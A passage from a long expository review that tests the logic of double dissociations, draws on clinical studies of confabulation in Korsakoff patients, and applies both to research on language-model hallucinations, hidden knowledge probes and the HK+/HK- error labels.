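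One copy is enough for a double dissociation. But 13,720 copies can be paired in about 94 million ways, and only 126 of those pairs dissociate, or about 1.3 in a million. These pairs arose by chance, and a researcher would have found one only by searching for extremes. One deficit was also far more common than the other. Plunkett and Bandelow note that a system with a separate route for each kind of verb might be expected to show a more even balance. The frequency of each deficit is therefore also evidence, which a report of two striking cases leaves out.

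### Tasks that share almost everything

Other objections don't rely on simulations. In *How Much Can We Learn from Double Dissociations?*, Chater imagines two tasks that share all their mechanisms except for one tiny component each. Damage to either component could abolish its task and leave the other untouched, producing an extreme double dissociation even though the tasks share nearly all their machinery. Similarly, one person may be allergic to prawns but not peanuts, and another to peanuts but not prawns, but this doesn't show that people digest the two foods with separate systems.

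A double dissociation doesn't require even tiny separate components. One blister may stop someone from throwing the javelin but not from putting the shot, and another may do the reverse, because the two events press on different parts of the hand even though both use the whole hand. Two tasks may also dissociate only because people can work around different injuries in each. Someone with an injured right hand can pick fruit with the left but can't write well with it. Someone with injured legs can write on a blackboard from a chair but can't reach the fruit. Writing and fruit-picking then dissociate in both directions, although healthy people use their legs and right hand for both.

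In each of these examples, we could still correctly conclude that something matters more to one task than to the other, even if only after the person is injured. But we couldn't infer how much the tasks share. Recall and checking in a language model could therefore dissociate perfectly and still have almost everything in common.

A double dissociation can also suggest parts that don't exist. In *Double Dissociation and Isolable Cognitive Processes*, Chater and Ganis (1991) damaged a simple electronic circuit that stores one bit and can perform either repetition or rehearsal. In repetition, it copies each incoming letter, "a" or "b", to its output. In rehearsal, it holds one letter regardless of later input. Five lesions abolished only repetition, nine abolished only rehearsal, and sixteen abolished both.

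One half of the circuit lets the input through or blocks it, the other half holds the latest value, and repetition and rehearsal both use both halves. The two tasks can still dissociate because a logic gate can fail in several ways. Its output may stick at 0 or at 1, or it may pass on one of its inputs and ignore the other, and these faults affect the two tasks very differently even when they are equally severe. The natural guess that each task has its own module misses this because it treats damage as an amount, so that a part only works more or less well.

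The circuit is tiny, so Shallice's objection to small networks applies fully to it. But it still shows that we can't label what a part does just by knowing which task is lost when that part is damaged. Chater and Ganis concluded that researchers also have to look at the biology.

### What patterns of loss can identify

Glymour (1994), in *On the Methods of Cognitive Neuropsychology*, asked more generally whether researchers could work out how the healthy mind is arranged if they eventually saw every pattern of loss that brain damage can cause.

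His answer depends on how damage works. To adapt one of his cases, suppose that people can take in a word by ear or by eye and produce it in speech or in writing. Each pairing of input and output is an ability, so there are four. Suppose also that all four run through a single central component. If damage can only destroy a component or connection completely, nobody with this arrangement could lose exactly one ability. Cutting the path from the ear would remove the ability both to say and to write heard words, and destroying the centre would remove all four abilities. A patient who has lost only the ability to write down heard words would therefore rule this arrangement out. On these assumptions, researchers can work out a good deal about how the mind is arranged, although they can never distinguish some arrangements that differ only in redundant structure.

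Now suppose that damage can be partial, and that some abilities demand more of a component than others. If writing down heard words is the most demanding ability, mild damage to the centre could remove it and nothing else, so the same patient no longer rules anything out. Glymour shows that a double dissociation can mislead in the same way. In his example, recognising ovals and recognising rectangles both require the same two modules, but ovals demand more of the first and rectangles demand more of the second. Partial damage to the first module leaves the patient unable to recognise only ovals, and partial damage to the second leaves the patient unable to recognise only rectangles. He concludes that even simple problems of this sort appear hopeless unless researchers already know which tasks demand most of which components.

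Guy Van Orden, Bruce Pennington and Gregory Stone raised a different objection in *What Do Double Dissociations Prove?* (2001). They argued that the search for pure cases, patients who have lost one ability and nothing else, assumes modularity and never tests it. To decide which patients are pure, researchers have to decide which other problems should disqualify a patient, and that depends on which modules they already believe in. When a case turns out to be less pure than it seemed, they can keep the assumption and look for a purer case or propose another module.

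This objection is strongest when researchers select their patients and publish the clearest cases. It is much weaker against an experiment that reports every lesion, as Juola and Plunkett's did, because nobody has to decide which cases are pure.

### The one-curve test

The case for cross-overs assumed that having more of a resource never makes performance worse. Christopher Kello and colleagues built a network that violates this assumption. As Davies describes it, they trained the network and then changed only its gain, a number that multiplies the signals reaching the hidden units. The network handled new items better than exceptions when the gain was too low, and exceptions better than new items when it was too high, so changing one number produced a double dissociation.

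In 1988, John Dunn and Kim Kirsner proposed a stricter criterion called the reversed association. It requires that scores on both tasks change in the same direction between one pair of conditions, and that one score rises while the other falls between another pair. The two pairs may share a condition.

The reasoning is short. Suppose that one process, working at level p, underlies both tasks, so that the scores are

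t₁ = g₁(p) and t₂ = g₂(p)

Suppose also that each function is monotonic, meaning it always rises with p or always falls. If both rise or both fall, the two scores move together; if only one rises, they move in opposite directions. Either way, plotting one score against the other gives a single curve that always rises or always falls. A reversed association cannot fit on such a curve, so at least one more process must affect the scores.

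The plot below illustrates this with the invented interventions from the previous section. N is the intact model. Intervention 1 lowers only its accuracy, and Intervention 2 lowers only its AUROC. Point 3 is a new intervention that lowers accuracy to 40% and AUROC to 0.60.

```
AUROC
0.85 |   1                       N
0.80 |
0.75 |
0.70 |
0.65 |
0.60 |           3
0.55 |
0.50 |                           2
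     +------------------------------
         30      40      50      60
         Forced-choice accuracy (%)
```

Without point 3, a single variable could explain what looked like a perfect double dissociation. Changing it in one direction would reduce accuracy, and changing it in the other would reduce AUROC. The line would run level from 1 to N and then straight down to 2, never rising. Point 3 rules out this explanation. Both scores fall from N to 3, while accuracy rises and AUROC falls from 1 to 2, so any curve through all four points must rise in one place and fall in another.

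Point 3 would have been unnecessary if Intervention 1 had also lowered AUROC slightly, say to 0.80. Both scores would then have fallen from N to 1, which would have completed the reversed association. Leaving AUROC fully intact looks more impressive, but a single dial could still explain it. In a real experiment, the small drop would have to be larger than chance could produce.

Kadlec and van Rooij, in *Beyond Existence*, examined what else follows from a reversed association, and found that it is less than Dunn and Kirsner had claimed. The argument collapses if either function can rise and then fall, since one process can then produce any pattern. And even when the functions are monotonic, the two processes need not be independent. Their counter-example has a first task that depends on the sum of two processes, where the first process completely determines the second:

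t₁ = p₁ + p₂, where p₂ = −p₁²

As p₁ increases from 0.2 to 0.5 to 0.8, the score on the first task rises from 0.16 to 0.25 and then falls back to 0.16. If the second task's score depends only on p₁ and rises with it, the two scores rise together at first and then move in opposite directions. This is a reversed association, even though neither process can change without the other changing too.

Dunn and Kirsner would count two processes that always change together as one, but Kadlec and van Rooij think they are still two. The choice matters here because recall and checking might be distinct processes that always change together. The test also doesn't identify the processes. Those behind the plot could be a dial and some general damage that makes the model worse at everything, neither of which is recall or checking.

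### Evidence without proof

Davies can accept nearly all of this. He thinks the simulations refute a rule of deduction that cognitive neuropsychology never relied on, because the field uses inference to the best explanation, as other sciences do. This is perhaps a little generous to earlier researchers. Bullinaria and Chater quote a 1976 paper in which Oscar Marin and colleagues expected dissociations, at the very least, to "yield a taxonomy of functional subsystems". The inference can still be useful even though some researchers overstated it.

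For Davies, the networks matter because they provide rival explanations. When theories of the mind were diagrams of boxes and arrows, a diagram with a separate box for each task explained a double dissociation and a diagram with shared boxes seemed to explain nothing. Researchers hardly had to choose. Now they have to compare the explanations, and Bayes' theorem shows how. Let T₁ be the theory that one route serves both tasks, T₂ the theory that there are two routes, and DD the double dissociation:

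Pr(T₂ | DD) / Pr(T₁ | DD) = [Pr(DD | T₂) / Pr(DD | T₁)] × [Pr(T₂) / Pr(T₁)]

The first bracket gives the strength of the evidence, and the second gives the odds before seeing it. If a double dissociation is ten times as likely with two routes as with one, observing it favours two routes. But if one route was 20 times as probable as two beforehand, one route is still twice as probable afterwards.

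Plunkett and Bandelow's lesions put Pr(DD | T₁) at about 1.3 in a million for their network, the share of pairs that dissociated. Davies suggests estimating Pr(DD | T₂) by inflicting the same random damage on a network with two routes, but he does not report a figure. Both estimates would have to account for how extensively researchers searched. A pattern that appears in one pair in a million is strong evidence if the first two patients show it, but weak if someone picked those two out of thousands.

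This partly answers Glymour too. Davies asks only for evidence that can favor one theory over another, not for a method guaranteed to find the right one. But to say how strongly a result favors one theory, researchers need to know how likely each theory makes that result, which requires some idea of how much each task demands of each component. Glymour asked for the same thing, so the two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Chater also allows that findings from patients can constrain theories, provided that researchers judge each case on its merits.

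### Checks for a claimed dissociation

Anyone who claims that a double dissociation reveals two processes should be able to show the following.

1. The interventions cross over on the two tasks by more than chance would produce.
2. Random damage of the same size, repeated many times, rarely has the same effects. The report gives every result and says how often each deficit occurred.
3. The effect does not come from a few test items, or from differences in how common or difficult the items are.
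4. It does not depend on a handful of units in a system too small to spread its work, and it persists in larger versions.
5. A plot of all the conditions, including the intact system, does not fit one curve that always rises or always falls.
6. The best explanation that uses a single process, worked out in enough detail to test, makes the result clearly less likely than the explanation that uses two.
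7. Some evidence besides the deficit itself shows what the damaged part does.

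## Does human confabulation come from lost memory, failed checking or both?

Patients who confabulate believe the false memories they report. Kopelman (2023), in *Observations on the Clinical Features of the Wernicke–Korsakoff Syndrome*, describes a patient, C, who confabulated for months. C was 61 and drank a bottle of whisky a day. Doctors diagnosed Wernicke–Korsakoff syndrome, a brain disorder caused by a lack of thiamine (vitamin B1). It was the early 2000s, but C thought the year was 1976 and that he was 42. After about ten weeks in a hospital in central London, he said he had been there for two days and that it was near the Essex coast. He also said he hadn't seen his brother for a long time because his brother had emigrated, but his brother visited him every week.

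C's IQ was 90, not far below the 101 that doctors estimated he had before his illness, but his memory was very poor. He recognised pictures he had just seen no better than chance. On questions about his own life, he got full marks for childhood and zero for recent years. Many of his wrong answers had once been true. For example, he said he had worked as an aircraft technician the previous year, but he had held that job three decades earlier.

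Clinicians have long divided confabulations into two kinds. *Substance abuse and susceptibility to false memory formation* traces the division to Bonhoeffer, who in 1901 separated dreamlike, spontaneous confabulations from those that patients produce out of embarrassment at a memory gap. Kopelman set out the version most used today in 1987. A provoked confabulation is a fairly brief wrong answer to a direct question or a memory test, and healthy people sometimes produce them too. A spontaneous confabulation needs no prompt and is usually more elaborate, and the patient may act on it. *Orbitofrontal Reality Filtering* (Schnider, 2013) describes a retired psychiatrist, in hospital after a burst blood vessel in the brain, who kept leaving therapy sessions because she was convinced she had patients to see.

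### Two failures together

The usual explanation is that memory loss leaves the patient with a wrong or misplaced memory, and damage to the frontal lobes stops the patient from rejecting it. The earlier formula for fabrication in models combines the same two failures.

Memory loss alone does not seem to be enough to cause confabulation. McCormick, Ciaramelli and colleagues reviewed studies of people with damage to the hippocampus in *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex* (2018), and knew of no equivalent of confabulation among them. These patients get individual facts wrong, but their accounts are consistent and they generally know that their memory is bad. Confabulation is instead associated with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the lower middle part of the frontal lobes. When Schnider's group superimposed the lesions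 of 14 patients who had been confused about reality for weeks or months, the lesions overlapped most at the back of the orbitofrontal cortex, which lies above the eye sockets and partly coincides with the ventromedial region.

This damage does not always lead to confabulation. Schnider acknowledges that only a minority of people with a typical lesion have lasting confusion, and that nearly all of those eventually recover. In *A neurophenomenological model for the role of the hippocampus in temporal consciousness*, Dalla Barba and La Corte (2015) count more than 20 brain areas where damage has preceded confabulation.

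Kopelman compared C with an earlier confabulating patient, AB, and with two patients he classed as non-confabulating, D and E. D had damage to both temporal lobes but not the frontal lobes, and E had the reverse. The table gives their scores on a standard interview, where higher numbers mean more confabulation. The last two rows are for questions that call for "I don't know".

| Type of question | C | AB | D (temporal) | E (frontal) | Healthy controls |
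|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts about oneself | 7 | 4.8 | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| Events in one's life | 11 | 15.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Time and place | 9 | 4.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| General knowledge | 2 | 7.8 | 1 | 0 | 5.0 |
| Unanswerable, general | 1 | 1.3 | 0 | 2 | 2.0 |
| Unanswerable, personal | 5 | 7.5 | 0 | 5 | 2.0 |

D's scores fit the two-part account well, but E's fit it less well. E reported no false events but got as many personal facts wrong as C did, so frontal damage may let some errors through even without damage to the temporal lobes. These are single patients, and their scores can be noisy. C, for example, did better on general knowledge than the two healthy controls.

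### What kind of checking fails?

According to the strategic retrieval account, people remember by searching memory and then checking what they find. The check has an early, unconscious stage, which gives a memory its "feeling of rightness", and a later, deliberate stage. Confabulators might fail at either. McCormick and colleagues report evidence for this account: confabulating patients with ventromedial damage accept even blatantly implausible claims about their own past. However, after studying a list such as "hill, valley, range", healthy people often falsely remember "mountain", and patients with ventromedial damage make that mistake less often, so the damage does not make people accept everything that seems to fit.

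A simpler version of the account attributes confabulation to a failure of the executive functions, the general abilities to plan, switch and control one's thinking. Some patients recover these abilities as they stop confabulating. However, in three studies by Schnider and his co-workers, spontaneous confabulators did no worse on executive tests than equally amnesic patients who did not confabulate. This is strong evidence against a general executive failure as the cause, but much weaker evidence against a fault in the feeling of rightness, which tests such as card sorting were not designed to measure.

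Schnider thinks confabulation results from the failure of a filter that marks memories unrelated to the present before any deliberate check. His test has two runs. In the first, people see a long series of pictures and point out any that repeat, which they can do from familiarity alone. The second run uses the same pictures, so all of them are familiar, and people must point out only those that have already appeared in that run. Healthy people find this easy. Amnesic patients who don't confabulate perform about as well on the second run as on the first, but patients who confuse reality increasingly point out pictures that have not yet appeared in the run. Individual patients stopped confabulating as their performance on the test recovered. In healthy people, brain activity distinguishes pictures familiar only from the first run after 200–300 milliseconds, before the activity associated with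 recognising them.

Schnider's evidence is more specific than the evidence for any other account, but it covers only confabulations that patients act on. Most patients who only give false answers in conversation pass his test. The test may also predict confabulation poorly when researchers select patients by the cause of their injury and do not match them for severity of amnesia.

Dalla Barba and La Corte attribute confabulation to a fault in "temporal consciousness", the capacity to experience events as belonging to one's own past, present or future, which they think depends on the hippocampus. In their account, a patient whose hippocampus is destroyed on both sides loses this capacity and becomes amnesic without confabulating. If at least part of the hippocampus survives but works with distorted information, the patient mistakes habits for particular events. A patient who has been in hospital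 for weeks may describe going to work when asked about yesterday. In an experiment by their group, people studied some items once and others four times. Confabulators, unlike other amnesic patients, tended to judge they had seen the repeated items only once.

The two camps disagree about whether confabulation requires some surviving hippocampus. Schnider maintains that even extensive hippocampal damage doesn't protect against confabulation. Dalla Barba and La Corte reply that in the cases offered as proof, some of the hippocampus survived or nobody had documented its complete destruction. Their claim is hard to test, because only a patient who confabulated after losing the entire hippocampus could refute it, and injuries rarely destroy all of it. The two camps are closer on the content of confabulations. Both hold that patients typically mistake when a memory belongs, and Schnider calls the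 temporal idea compatible with his own.

The oldest account is that patients fill gaps in their memory. Bortolotti (2017), in *Stranger than Fiction*, gives the example of Henry, who had been married for 30 years but said it had been four months. Asked how he could have four children after four months, he said they were adopted. The second answer looks like an attempt to make sense of the first. Schnider accepts that gap filling explains some confabulations in conversation, but he found no link between gap filling and the confabulations that patients act on.

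In Kopelman's table, patients C and AB gave no more false answers than the controls to general questions that nobody could answer, such as who won the World Cup in 1977, a year with no tournament. If they were simply filling gaps, they should have answered these questions too, instead of saying "I don't know". They did worse on unanswerable personal questions, such as what they did on a particular day years ago. A habit such as going to work might supply an answer to a personal question, whereas nothing comes to mind for the World Cup. If so, these patients can still withhold an answer, but they fail to doubt some of the memories that come to mind. In the terms used for models, that suggests a misleading monitoring signal more than a low answering threshold.

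### What a treatment trial changed

Triviño, Ródenas and colleagues (2017), in *Effectiveness of a neuropsychological treatment for confabulations after brain injury*, tested whether confabulators could learn to check their memories. Their 20 patients had confabulated for at least three months. Ten received nine treatment sessions over three weeks while the other ten waited. In each session, patients studied 12 items, such as pictures, news stories or photographs of themselves, and recalled them immediately and again ten minutes later. The therapist then pointed out every error and showed the original item again. She also told patients to pay closer attention to the items and to give no answer rather than guess.

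The researchers measured the results in separate sessions without feedback, using material that did not appear in the treatment.

| Average number of responses | Treated: before | Treated: after | Waiting: before | Waiting: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confabulations | 30.0 | 8.1 | 29.9 | 35.5 |
| Correct answers | 22.0 | 42.6 | 20.9 | 22.0 |
| No answer | 26.3 | 22.3 | 29.5 | 19.2 |

By these averages, 42% of the answers treated patients gave were correct before treatment and 84% afterwards. More caution alone would not produce this pattern, because patients who had only raised their threshold for answering would have left more questions unanswered without getting more right. Better learning could explain part of the change, since patients had practised attending to this sort of material.

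A standard word-list test separates memory from checking more clearly. Fifteen patients eventually received the treatment, including five from the waiting group. Before treatment, they recalled an average of 1.6 of the 16 words after a short delay, and after treatment they recalled 1.9, so their memory hardly changed. But the number of words they wrongly added in free recall fell from 11.8 to 5.4. The researchers didn't repeat this test at the end of the waiting period, so taking it twice could explain some of that fall.

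Triviño and colleagues argue that three weeks is too short to rebuild a process that injury has destroyed. They infer that the patients could still check their memories deliberately but did not, because no conflict between memories prompted them to. That seems plausible, and it means that patients who fail to check may still be able to. The trial can't establish which process changed, because the treatment trained attention, caution and awareness of errors together. It was also small. The therapist knew who was in which group, the waiting patients received no alternative treatment, and the researchers analysed the first six patients in each group before recruiting the rest. They also excluded people with a history of alcohol abuse, so it is unclear whether the treatment would have helped C.

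### One dissociation or two?

Patients with hippocampal damage who do not confabulate have impaired memory but intact checking, which is one half of a double dissociation. The other half requires people whose checking has failed but whose memory is intact. Such people are hard to find among confabulators because most confabulators are amnesic, and Schnider includes amnesia in his description of spontaneous confabulation.

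The two-part account predicts this difficulty, because someone whose memories are nearly all correct has few errors to catch and will rarely confabulate even if their checking fails. Counting confabulations is therefore a poor way to find failed checking without memory loss. A better test is to ask people to judge their own memory and see whether their judgements are accurate.

*The neural basis of metacognitive ability* describes a comparison between patients with Korsakoff's syndrome and other amnesic patients whose recognition memory was equally good. The Korsakoff patients were worse at feeling-of-knowing judgements, which are predictions of whether they would recognise an answer they couldn't recall. Later studies found that people with frontal damage who were not amnesic also judged their own memory poorly. Together with the results from the hippocampal patients, these findings make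 a double dissociation between memory and monitoring likely, although combining different studies gives weaker evidence than finding a cross-over on one pair of tests.

Damage to the right ventromedial prefrontal cortex made feeling-of-knowing judgements less accurate but left confidence judgements intact. AUROC, the measure of monitoring used for models, is based on confidence in answers already produced. The evidence that monitoring can fail in patients with intact memory may therefore concern a different ability from the one researchers measure in models.

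Checking may also involve two abilities that can fail separately: monitoring memory and using the result to make a decision. *Memory monitoring and memory control in chronic stroke patients* asked people to predict which word pairs they would remember, then let them choose how long to restudy each pair. Two patients predicted badly but still based their study time on their predictions. Two others predicted well but did not use their predictions to decide what to restudy. This double dissociation between monitoring and control resembles the difference between a weak signal and a signal that hardly affects the decision. However, the evidence comes from four patients, one patient in each group had frontal damage, and the task involved choosing what to restudy rather than whether to answer.

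### Clinical measures applied to models

Researchers who apply the word "confabulation" to language models often keep only part of its clinical meaning. Kim and colleagues associate it with absent memory, and use "semantic illusion" for errors a model makes despite having the relevant information. By that standard, several of C's statements would be hard to classify as confabulations, because he was drawing on real memories from the wrong decade.

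*The Character of Confabulation* (2026) turns Kopelman's 1987 distinction into measurements. The researchers collected 200 responses to trivia questions from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model that can reason in writing before it answers. They measured how much the model elaborated, and estimated how confidently it delivered an answer from how evenly it spread its probability over possible next tokens. They treated the gap between its reported and actual confidence as a sign of failed self-monitoring. Their automatic labels agreed fairly well with 50 labels assigned by hand (a kappa of 0.71, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect).

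With reasoning off, the model refused 69% of questions and got 3% right. With reasoning on, it refused none, got 17% right and confabulated on 66%. The researchers classed 29% of responses as spontaneous confabulations and 37% as provoked. But every response followed a direct question, so all the confabulations were provoked in the clinical sense. The labels describe how confident and elaborate an answer is, but they can't show whether it came unprompted or whether anyone would act on it.

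The comparison also doesn't show that reasoning damaged the model's monitoring. Most of the increase in false answers could have come from a lower threshold for answering, since the model went from attempting at most 31% of questions to attempting all of them. A test of monitoring would make the model answer every question in both conditions and compare how well its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones.

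*Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard, 2026) adapted a test of whether people can tell what they perceived from what they imagined. The researchers tested six models from the Gemma and Llama families on word pairs. They either gave the model both words or had it supply the second. They then asked it where the second word had come from and how confident it was.

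When asked immediately where each word came from, every model correctly identified all the words it had produced itself. When asked after a whole block of pairs, the models' average accuracy fell to 48% for their own words and was 66% for words they had been given, compared with 50% for guessing. Some errors began before the models judged a word's source, when they failed to copy a word they had been given and wrote another instead. In the immediate test, this copying failure was the strongest predictor of misjudging the word's source.

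When Llama 3.3 70B was told whether its answers were right, it became slightly better at telling the two sources apart in the shorter version of the delayed test. But the AUROC of its confidence was only 0.34, so a wrong judgement usually came with more confidence than a right one. This looks like a dissociation between performance and monitoring, but the AUROC was low partly because the calculation pooled two kinds of word. If a model is more confident about one kind but makes more of its mistakes there, the pooled AUROC can fall below 0.5 even when confidence is informative within each kind. For words Llama had been given, its confidence tracked its accuracy better with feedback than without.

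Feedback also made the models as a group more likely to miscopy words, whereas it seemed to help Triviño's patients. The feedback was very different, though, because the therapist showed patients the original item, while the models received only a right-or-wrong verdict on each response.

The larger problem is that identifying the source of a word does not establish whether a claim is true. A model could correctly report that it had produced the answer "chess" about Michael Batkin without having any information about whether he plays chess. A delay in a conversation is also not much like amnesia, because the model's attention layers can still draw on the earlier exchange as long as it remains in the input, whereas C had no transcript of the previous ten weeks to consult.

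## Can missing knowledge be told apart from knowledge the model fails to use?

Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024) found in *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations* that Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, correctly gives "polar bear" as Greenland's national animal, but answers "Arctic fox" if the prompt first tells it to be truthful. The second answer is an access failure, because the model can give the right one. If it had answered "Arctic fox" every time, the same error would have looked like a knowledge gap. To tell the two apart, researchers have to decide how to look for the right answer and what to accept as evidence that the model has it.

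### What counts as knowing

The simplest test is to ask the model the same question several times. A model assigns a probability to each possible next token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, while sampling draws one at random according to the probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often sampling picks a less probable token. If the right answer comes up every time, or often enough, researchers count the fact as known.

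A paraphrase test varies the wording of a question, and its result depends on whether one correct answer is enough to pass. Calderon and colleagues used a strict test of recall, which required a model to pass all four questions, and a lenient test of whether the model held the fact at all. A model passed the lenient test if it was right in more than half of eight attempts on either of two tasks, both of which began with the Wikipedia passage leading up to the fact. Part of the gap between holding a fact and recalling it may therefore come from the difference in passing rules. A model with an independent 90% chance of passing each recall question would pass all four only 66% of the time.

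Probes can look for facts that a model never states. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, collected many possible answers to each question, scored each answer, and measured how often right answers outscored wrong ones:

K = (right–wrong pairs in which the right answer scores higher) / (all right–wrong pairs)

The score can be the probability that the model produces the answer, the probability it gives to "True" when asked whether the answer is correct, or the output of a probe. In one example, the question to Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model, is which company produces the Volvo B58. The Volvo B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but "B58" is also the name of a BMW engine.

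| Candidate answer | Probability of producing it | Probability of "True" | Probe score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BMW (wrong) | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Volvo (right) | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group (wrong) | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines (wrong) | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis (wrong) | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| Volvo Buses (right) | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| **Pairs ranked correctly** | **3 of 8** | **5 of 8** | **8 of 8** |

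Whether Gemma counts as knowing who makes the bus depends on the test. Six samples would miss "Volvo" about 93% of the time, so a short sampling test would probably count the fact as unknown. "Volvo" did appear in the researchers' 1,000 samples, so the fact counts as known if any success is enough, though the model may simply have copied the word from the question. If the answer must exactly match the reference, "Volvo Buses", the fact counts as unknown, because that answer never appeared. By the probe's ranking, Gemma knows the fact perfectly. But the probe scored "Volvo" only 0.015 above "BMW Group", and it gave every candidate a score below 0.5, so it would have rejected them all as a yes-or-no test.

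### Facts that probes detect and models do not produce

Gekhman and colleagues ran this comparison on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, using three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They trained the probe on other questions. In all 12 combinations of model and topic, it ranked more pairs correctly than any score based on the model's output probabilities. Its advantage averaged 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. They call this advantage hidden knowledge.

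For 9% of the questions, the model never produced the right answer in 1,000 attempts, yet the probe ranked that answer above every wrong one once the researchers added it to the list. The model's failure to produce such answers limits how useful its hidden knowledge can be. Letting the probe choose among the model's own answers raised average accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%. Accuracy reached 32.0% only when the researchers added the missing right answers.

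The probe may be recognising plausible answers rather than detecting stored facts. Someone who has never heard of the Volvo B58 might pick "Volvo Buses" from a list because the name fits. Chance also matters when the list is short, since a random ranking would put one right answer above four wrong ones a fifth of the time. But a simple preference for probable answers can't explain the result. In training, the right answers were the model's own top choices and the wrong ones were random samples, so a probe that had learned to favour probable answers would have given low rankings to answers the model didn't produce.

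The wrong answers also have to be believable. *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025) criticises the data behind an earlier truth probe because it included statements such as "The zebra uses flying for locomotion". Gekhman and colleagues avoided this problem by using the models' own mistakes.

Multiple-choice tests also show that models can have enough information to recognise an answer that they fail to produce. Calderon and colleagues found that 12 of 13 models recalled facts less often when the question reversed the order in which the source text presented them. GPT-5's recall rate was 74% on reverse questions and 82.9% on direct ones. When the models could choose from a list, reverse questions were no harder than direct ones, and for nine models they were easier.

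### HK- and HK+

In 2024, Simhi and colleagues introduced two labels for errors, or hallucinations (H), based on whether the model has the knowledge (K) to answer correctly. HK- means that it lacks the knowledge, and HK+ means that it errs despite having it. They applied their method, WACK ("Wrong Answers despite having Correct Knowledge"), to Mistral-7B-v0.3, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, using general-knowledge questions from TriviaQA and Natural Questions.

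1. Ask each question six times, once with greedy decoding and five times at a temperature of 0.5. The prompt includes three other questions with their answers as examples.
2. If no answer matches the reference, label the question HK-. If all six match, treat the fact as known. Set aside everything in between.
3. Ask the known questions again with a different prompt. If the answer is now wrong, label the error HK+.

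Some of the new prompts asked for truthful answers. Others asked for help in the voice of a character, such as a nervous grandmother. The "Alice-Bob" prompt, which contained spelling mistakes, described two students who needed only half marks to pass a test. These prompts caused errors on 4–14% of the known questions. A harsher "snowballing" prompt, which included three wrong answers to other questions, caused errors on 11–24% of them.

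Some of the errors may have come from the number of example questions rather than the new wording. The milder prompts contained only one example, while the knowledge test had three. In the researchers' own checks, labels assigned without examples agreed with those assigned with examples only about 80% of the time.

Simhi and colleagues then added an instruction to be factual and precise regardless of any problems in the text. It corrected 9–51% of the HK+ errors, depending on the model, questions and prompt, but only 1–3% of the HK- errors. They concluded that better prompting can help with HK+ errors, whereas HK- errors call for an outside source or abstention. The advice is sound, but the labeling partly guaranteed the result, because the model had already answered every HK+ question correctly six times under another prompt and had failed every HK- question six times.

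### Adding certainty

When a model knows the right answer but gives a wrong one, its uncertainty often doesn't reveal the error, according to *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues, 2025). The researchers used the Alice-Bob prompt and a new one in which a child asks for help with a big school project. Neither gave the model any false information about the question. In 10–40% of the resulting HK+ errors, the model's certainty was above the researchers' threshold. They named these errors CHOKE, for "Certain Hallucinations Overriding Known Evidence".

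Training a model to follow instructions made its certainty a worse guide to whether its answer was correct. Mistral assigned a probability of at least 0.5 to about 20% of its wrong answers, while its instruction-trained version assigned at least 0.9 to about 20% of its own.

In October 2025, *HACK* made certainty a second axis alongside knowledge, which gives four categories of error.

| | High certainty | Low certainty |
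|---|---|---|
| **Knowledge present (HK+)** | Certainty misalignment | Hesitation |
| **Knowledge absent (HK-)** | Uninformed guess | Informed hedging |

An answer classed as "informed hedging" may contain no hedge, because certainty here is measured from the model's probabilities, not its tone.

*HACK* used the same three models and two sets of questions as the 2024 study. In the six-answer test, the models were right every time on 65–67% of the TriviaQA questions and never right on 29–32%. On Natural Questions, the figures were 31–35% and 60–64%. Only 3–5% of questions in each set fell in between. To study certainty, Simhi and colleagues added instruction-trained versions of the models and wrote 56 prompts meant to resemble ordinary use.

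They measured certainty as the probability of the answer's first token, as that token's lead over the second most probable token, and as semantic entropy, which measures how much repeated answers differ in meaning. For each measure, they set the threshold that best separated right answers from errors, using equal numbers of both. Between 9% and 43% of HK+ errors had certainty above the threshold.

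That is a share of HK+ errors, not of all errors. On Natural Questions, realistic prompts made Mistral err on about 9% of the facts it knew, and up to 42% of those errors were confident. Confident errors therefore affected up to roughly 4% of the facts it knew, or about 1% of all the questions. The threshold for "confident" can also be low. In one test in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, a wrong answer counted as confident if the probability of its first token was just above 0.5.

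Both studies argue that these errors are more than noise because they recur across prompts. For Mistral on Natural Questions, the overlap between prompts was 41% for confident errors and 14% for random sets of HK+ errors of the same size. But a wrong answer with a high probability should recur after a small change of wording anyway, so the overlap shows that the errors are stable but not that they have a distinct cause.

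### The steering check

The six-answer test can't show whether an HK- fact is absent or just hard to retrieve. In *HACK*, Simhi and colleagues therefore used steering to check their labels. They reasoned that steering supplies no outside facts, so it can produce a right answer only if the model already has the knowledge.

They averaged the model's activations over examples of wrong answers (H) and right answers (F), and used the difference to shift the activation E for a new question:

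E′ = E + α(F − H)

Here α sets the steering strength. They steered the 48 attention heads that best distinguished wrong answers from right ones, using separate vectors for HK+ and HK-. Steering corrected up to 22% of HK+ errors and less than 8% of HK- errors. The results for realistic prompts on TriviaQA were typical.

| Share of errors corrected | HK+ | HK- |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 21.2% | 4.7% |
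| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.8% | 4.9% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 18.5% | 6.3% |

The difference is consistent, but it can't validate the labels as firmly as the researchers suggest. Sampling assigns the labels and steering is meant to confirm them independently, but it can do so only if we already accept that a successful correction proves knowledge. Steering also corrected some HK- errors. Either the model knew those answers and the labels were wrong, or it guessed them after steering made its first answer less likely, in which case a correction doesn't prove knowledge. Treating the corrected cases as hidden knowledge would make steering part of the definition of knowledge, so it would no longer be an independent test.

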